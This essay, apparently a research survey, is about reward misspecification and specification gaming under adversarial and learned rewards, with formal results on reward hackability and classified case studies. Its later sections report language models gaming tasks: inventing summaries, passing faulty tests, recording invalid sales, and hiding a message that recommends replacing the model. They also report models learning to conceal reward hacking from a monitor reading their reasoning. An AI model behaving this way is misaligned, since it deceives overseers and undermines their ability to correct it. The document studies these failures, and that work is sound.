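Even if every output were right for its input, it would be right only in the sense of resembling the data. A purely adversarial reward defines the goal only through the data, so any fault in the data becomes part of the goal.

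If people drop a block in 5% of their demonstrations, a perfect imitator drops it just as often. If an agent never dropped it, an ideal discriminator would give success a reward of log(1.95), or 0.67, while the reward for a drop, which would now occur only in the data, would be unbounded. Retraining the discriminator would therefore push the agent back toward the demonstrators' error rate. Similarly, when the reference images come from another model, as in Adv-GRPO, the reward also favors the typical features of that model's images.

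Photographs have a different limitation, since they show what faces look like but not what a drawing is for. A drawing might help someone recognise a suspect, amuse a child or teach anatomy, and each purpose calls for different details. If the SPIRAL++ agents had matched their data perfectly, as a defender of the method would want, they would have produced photographs, without the abstraction that made the results interesting and was the best argument for the method.

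More data of the same kind would repeat these faults and omissions, and training against a larger discriminator would reproduce them more exactly. Paired examples help only if they contain the missing information, for example by matching photographs with drawings that people made for the intended purpose.

### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Another possibility is to infer the purpose from the examples, as inverse reinforcement learning does by searching for a reward that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how ambiguous the reward remains even with unlimited data.

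The simplest ambiguity is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state s, and replace the reward R₁ for moving from s to s′ with

R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The two rewards therefore make the same behaviour optimal. (SPIRAL++'s stepwise reward has the same form without the factor γ.)

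Skalse and colleagues also give the exact condition for optimal behaviour. A reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

average of (R₂ + γΨ(next state)) ≤ Ψ(current state)

for every action in every state, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. The condition puts no limit on how far the other actions fall short. If a demonstrator always steers around a vase, the recordings fit a reward in which breaking it hardly matters and one in which breaking it is a disaster. Recordings of behaviour reveal even less about situations the demonstrator never enters.

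This ambiguity does no harm as long as the agent acts optimally in the same environment, because every reward that fits has the same optimal actions there, but it can do harm when conditions change. Adversarial imitation can avoid much of the ambiguity because it only needs to match the behaviour, not recover a reward for later use.

For example, an action might lead to outcome A or B with equal probability, with a true reward of 1 either way. A reward of 3 for A and −1 for B has the same average, so no demonstration in that environment can rule it out. If the action always leads to B in a new environment, the true reward is still 1 but the alternative gives −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen on any scale. Wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the original behaviour can give the actions any expected values at all. (The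 result applies to rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself.)

More demonstrations from the same environment can't close this gap, because the theorems already assume unlimited data. A larger discriminator would have nothing more to learn from those demonstrations. Pairing each situation with the demonstrator's action doesn't help either, because the theorems assume that too. Adding a different kind of evidence narrows the gap whenever each source rules out some rewards that the other allows. Most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. Their results also assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or makes mistakes in a known pattern, and they acknowledge that people rarely do either perfectly.

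## When a surprising solution counts as specification gaming

Specification gaming satisfies the literal objective but misses the outcome the designer wanted. CycleGAN's hidden signal qualifies because the system rebuilt its photographs almost perfectly without relying on the streets and buildings in the map. If a robot never learns to lift a block because its discriminator has memorised the starting layouts, that is an ordinary training failure, since the robot does badly on the objective as well as missing the intended outcome. The stick-figure faces are the reverse of gaming. Their makers liked them, but they did badly on the literal objective because the discriminators could always tell them from photographs.

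### One ability behind gaming and novelty

Krakovna and colleagues attribute both specification gaming and welcome surprises to the same ability to find solutions that the designer did not foresee. Their example of a welcome surprise is Move 37, a pivotal move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and that human experts did not expect. The agent that flipped the red block over was inventive in the same way. But AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, whereas the block agent's designers wanted stacking and rewarded the height of the block's bottom face, which was a poor proxy for it. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say that there is no objective way to distinguish the two.

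On this account, the fault lies in the specification, not the learning algorithm. Someone who only wants to test an algorithm may welcome an exploit, because it shows that the algorithm can find high rewards. A better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so specifying the task correctly can matter more as algorithms improve.

Dividing the blame this way is harder when the reward is adversarial, because a learning algorithm also produces the reward. If a discriminator memorises layouts, that flaw in its training becomes part of the agent's specification.

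By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming in a public list, which includes CycleGAN. An older copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes only the behaviour, in which the system hid information in the map where people couldn't detect it. A later copy, posted as *Goal Misgeneralisation*, adds the intended goal of converting aerial photographs into street maps and back, and the misspecified goal of minimising the distance between the original and recovered photographs. The entry therefore attributes the behaviour to the hand-written reconstruction term and does not mention the discriminators.

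Both copies also include an example of a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that made a success classifier output a probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier was frozen, so the example is evidence about fixed rewards.

### A formal test for a pair of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise by representing the designer's wishes as a reward of their own. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under this true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy, the reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, such that

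J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An agent that switches from π′ to π then raises its training reward while making the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. The table compares this reward with two proxies, one that rewards only the attic and one that rewards the attic and the bedroom. The last row is an addition to their example.

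| What the robot cleans | True reward | Attic-only proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen always, attic nine times in ten | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is not hackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Each room this proxy leaves out is worth no more than a room it counts, so a plan with a higher proxy reward is never worse for the owner.

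If the robot can also act at random, this guarantee no longer holds. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and the plan in the last row earns 0.9, but the owner would much prefer the plan in the last row.

The main theorem shows that this always happens. If the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

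J(π) = sum over states s and actions a of R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. An agent that can act at random can adjust these counts slightly in any possible direction. Two sets of weights that rank policies differently will then disagree about some small adjustment.

Considering only policies that are close to the best under the proxy doesn't help, because the same small adjustments are possible there. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, such as the robot's eight fixed plans, there is a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and can't be hacked.

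Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. A hackable pair of rewards therefore need not lead to hacking. The theorem does show that a proxy's resemblance to the true reward is not enough reason to trust it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation, which fits the good results from using anchors with image generators.

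They also suggest imitation learning as a possible alternative to optimising rewards. Adversarial imitation does not fit this distinction neatly, since it imitates by optimising a reward.

### When the reward changes with the agent

The definition compares two policies under the same proxy, but an adversarial reward depends on the policy being trained. The discriminator that scores π has trained on π's output, and it would have learned something different if the agent had followed π′.

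One way around this is to freeze the discriminator at a particular moment and treat its output as the proxy. In the two-image example from the first section, the data are 80% type A and the agent starts with 20%. Under the discriminator for that starting state, an agent that makes only type A earns 1.61 per image, while an agent that matches the data earns

0.8 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 1.33.

The wrong policy thus scores higher under the frozen reward. But in adversarial training, the policy changes only slightly before the discriminator changes too, so a flaw in the frozen reward does not determine the final policy.

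*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also applies the definition one step at a time. At step t, it compares only the best policy for the current proxy with a reference policy, and gives a result under which the proxy and the true reward are not hackable for that pair. This guarantee is much weaker than one about all policies. And when the proxy keeps changing, steps that each raise the current reward may not add up to progress. For example, an agent that alternates between two tricks, as in the cycle Christiano warned about, can gain reward at every switch without making any overall progress.

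Another approach is to score each policy with the best discriminator for that policy. This gives a fixed ranking in which a perfect match scores highest, at log 2, or 0.693. The theorem doesn't cover this ranking, because the weights in the sum now depend on the policy, but the ranking can still conflict with what the designer wants. If the demonstrators drop a block 5% of the time, an agent that drops it equally often scores 0.693 and an agent that never drops it scores 0.668.

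Real discriminators are limited and lag behind the agent, so the actual reward also depends on the history of training. As a result, the usual warning sign of reward hacking, a rising reward with falling quality, may be missing. When CoRE's developers retrained their reward model without the later additions, it scored real and generated videos about the same, yet the generated videos eventually showed no motion. Researchers need a measure from outside the training loop, such as task success or human ratings, to detect hacking under an adversarial reward.

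### Where the mismatch lies

The table groups the main cases by which part of the training setup failed to express what the designer wanted.

| Location of the mismatch | Case | What the system did | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term beside the discriminator | CycleGAN's maps | Hid the photograph in the map to reduce a hand-written reconstruction error | Yes |
| A fixed term beside the discriminator | Live accompaniment without hand-written penalties | Produced invalid chords while collecting the harmony reward | Yes |
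| The conversion of score to reward | Imitation with a reward that is negative early in training | Ended episodes early to avoid further penalties | Yes |
| The discriminator's judgement | Video generation with a retrained reward model | Made nearly static videos | Probably |
| The discriminator's judgement | Lifting a block beside two irrelevant blocks | Failed to learn, because the reward was uninformative | No |
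| The target data | Brain scans translated with an unbalanced target set | Added or removed tumours | Doubtful |
| The target data | Omniglot characters | Drew accurate letters with unnatural pen movements | Doubtful |
| Nowhere | Portraits with simulated wet paint | Painted a head of hair in one or two strokes | No |
| Nowhere, on balance | Faces in 17 strokes | Drew circles, dots and lines | Doubtful |

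The location of the fault determines which repair can work. Retraining the discriminator can correct errors in its scores, but it can't remove a bad reconstruction term, change the sign of a reward or supply information missing from the target data.

Some cases have more than one cause. CycleGAN's discriminators also failed to prevent the hidden signal, but the table puts the case under the fixed term, as the public list does, because the signal would have been useless without that term.

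The static videos are probably a case of specification gaming, because the reward model didn't penalise the loss of movement enough to prevent it. This is uncertain because the generator never reached its target score.

### The doubtful cases

The abstract faces are the hardest to classify. They are not specification gaming, because they fail at realism, but the reward might still seem misspecified. If people prefer the stick figures to realistic portraits, the stick figures should have received the higher reward.

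On the other hand, Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of the specification, and here that included a thin brush and a limit of 17 strokes. On that view, the task was to make the most photograph-like picture possible under those constraints. A circle with eyes, a nose and a mouth may be a very good answer, in which case the agents did the task they were given and the result was simply unexpected.

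The second reading is more convincing, because the researchers chose the limits themselves and the faces kept the features that make a face recognisable. But it does not cover the agents that painted small variations on a single face. They failed to reproduce the variety in the data, however appealing that face was. If drawings are judged by whether people like them, the same drawing can be reclassified from a failure to a discovery without any change in the reward or the agent, so it is safer to write down the intended outcome before training.

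With the brain scans, the objective was clearly misspecified. In the earlier example, where tumours appear in half the source scans but only 10% of the target scans, a perfectly accurate translator earns an average reward of

0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 1.03 = 0.61,

while a system that changes enough scans to match the target set earns 0.69. The doubt is about the word "gaming". The system satisfied the literal objective and missed the intended outcome, which is all the definition requires. Yet it used no loophole, since matching the target set was the whole purpose of the adversarial term. *Goal Misgeneralisation* says that specification gaming refers particularly to behaviours that are "clearly hacks", and a system that reproduces the proportions in its data hardly fits that description. The broader definition is more useful in a hospital, where a false tumour is equally dangerous either way.

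Whether the Omniglot agents gamed their specification depends on what their designers wanted. The odd pen movements were harmless if the designers wanted only accurate letters, but if they wanted natural handwriting from the start, the agents satisfied an objective that left out how the pen should move. The penalties the researchers added show that they came to care about the movements.

Two related problems are distinct from all of these. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the reward process itself, for example by taking over the computer that stores its reward and setting the value high. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the system keeps its abilities in new situations without keeping the intended goal.

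Whether a surprising solution counts as specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation can depend on a fact about training that nobody recorded. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* considers a language model that answers when it should perhaps have declined. If raters would have preferred a refusal, the reward was right and the model learned the wrong goal; otherwise, the model was gaming its specification. For an adversarial reward, the distinction depends on how the discriminator would have scored the intended behaviour, which can change from one update to the next.

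### What stronger agents do with flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan and colleagues (2022) is an early study of the risk. Skalse and colleagues report that it tested hand-built proxy rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward first rose with the proxy, then collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2018 with a learned reward for Atari games.

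A sudden collapse is dangerous because good early results can lead people to trust the reward. It can come from better optimisation alone, because the agent may find a high-scoring exploit that it had previously missed. But these experiments used fixed rewards, so they don't show whether a discriminator that keeps training would detect the exploit in time.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about language models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended:

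- **Data entry.** The model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The scoring program checks only the format and length of each summary, so an invented one passes.
- **Programming.** Two settings, one easy and one hard, include a test with a wrong expected answer. The model games the task if it submits code that passes every test.
- **Sales.** The model is short of its quarterly quota and can reach it only by recording invalid sales.
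- **Customer service.** The model has to give every customer a link for rating its work. The measure is how much more often it leaves out the link for a rude customer than for a friendly one.
- **Email.** The model decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends replacing it with a better assistant. The measure is how much more often it hides this message than a similar one about replacing a different tool.
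- **Multiple choice.** In two settings, the prompt indicates that a wrong answer or a misaligned action will score highly.

Every frontier model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

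Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from examples of reasoning. On average, the rate of gaming rose by 301% in the data-entry and programming settings and by 43% in the others.

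They could not determine how much of this came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. Some of the earlier models also struggled to make progress on the more complicated tasks, so they had fewer chances to game them.

Increasing reasoning effort had a smaller effect. All six models with adjustable effort gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. The rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which started low. Designers often don't know the exploit in advance, so they couldn't write such an instruction.

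This suite measures what models do after training, and none of its rewards comes from an image discriminator. Its results support the general concern that reinforcement learning can teach a model habits that carry over to new tasks. A small painting policy that learns one task from scratch has much less opportunity to carry habits over than a general-purpose model does.

### The risk of a less visible exploit

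Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of reward hacking, raise a concern that applies directly to retrained judges. If a policy and its evaluator adapt only to each other, they may settle into a stable state in which the hacking continues but is harder to detect. The survey's evidence comes from other researchers' experiments on language models:

- Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning while it worked on coding tasks. The monitor detected reward hacking well, but when they made it part of the training signal, models could learn to keep hacking and leave their intentions out of the reasoning.
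- Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slowed the decline in true quality, with smaller gains each time.
- Researchers who let a model generate all of its own rewards often failed to get a reliable evaluator without some outside human data.

Baker and colleagues' result supports the warning most directly, because the exploit survived and became less visible. The other two results show that retraining has limits, but they don't show concealment. Wang and colleagues still recommend adversarial training, with the evaluator and policy trained against each other and outside data on human preferences used to keep the two from drifting together.

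CycleGAN's hidden signal is the closest parallel in images, but the system had no model of an overseer to deceive, and there is no record of a visible exploit becoming fainter as the discriminator improved.

Researchers have documented several harms from image-based adversarial objectives in experiments: hidden information in translated images, false or missing tumours in medical scans, nearly static videos, and robots that failed to learn. Much of this work did not involve reinforcement learning. Robots have also exploited image classifiers, but in the clearest examples the classifier was frozen.

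Other harms are inferred from different systems. Researchers used numerical states when they demonstrated the bias toward ending episodes early or prolonging them, and fixed rewards when they demonstrated the sudden collapses in true reward. The evidence that gaming carries over to unrelated tasks, or that a model learns to hide its intentions from a monitor, comes from language models.
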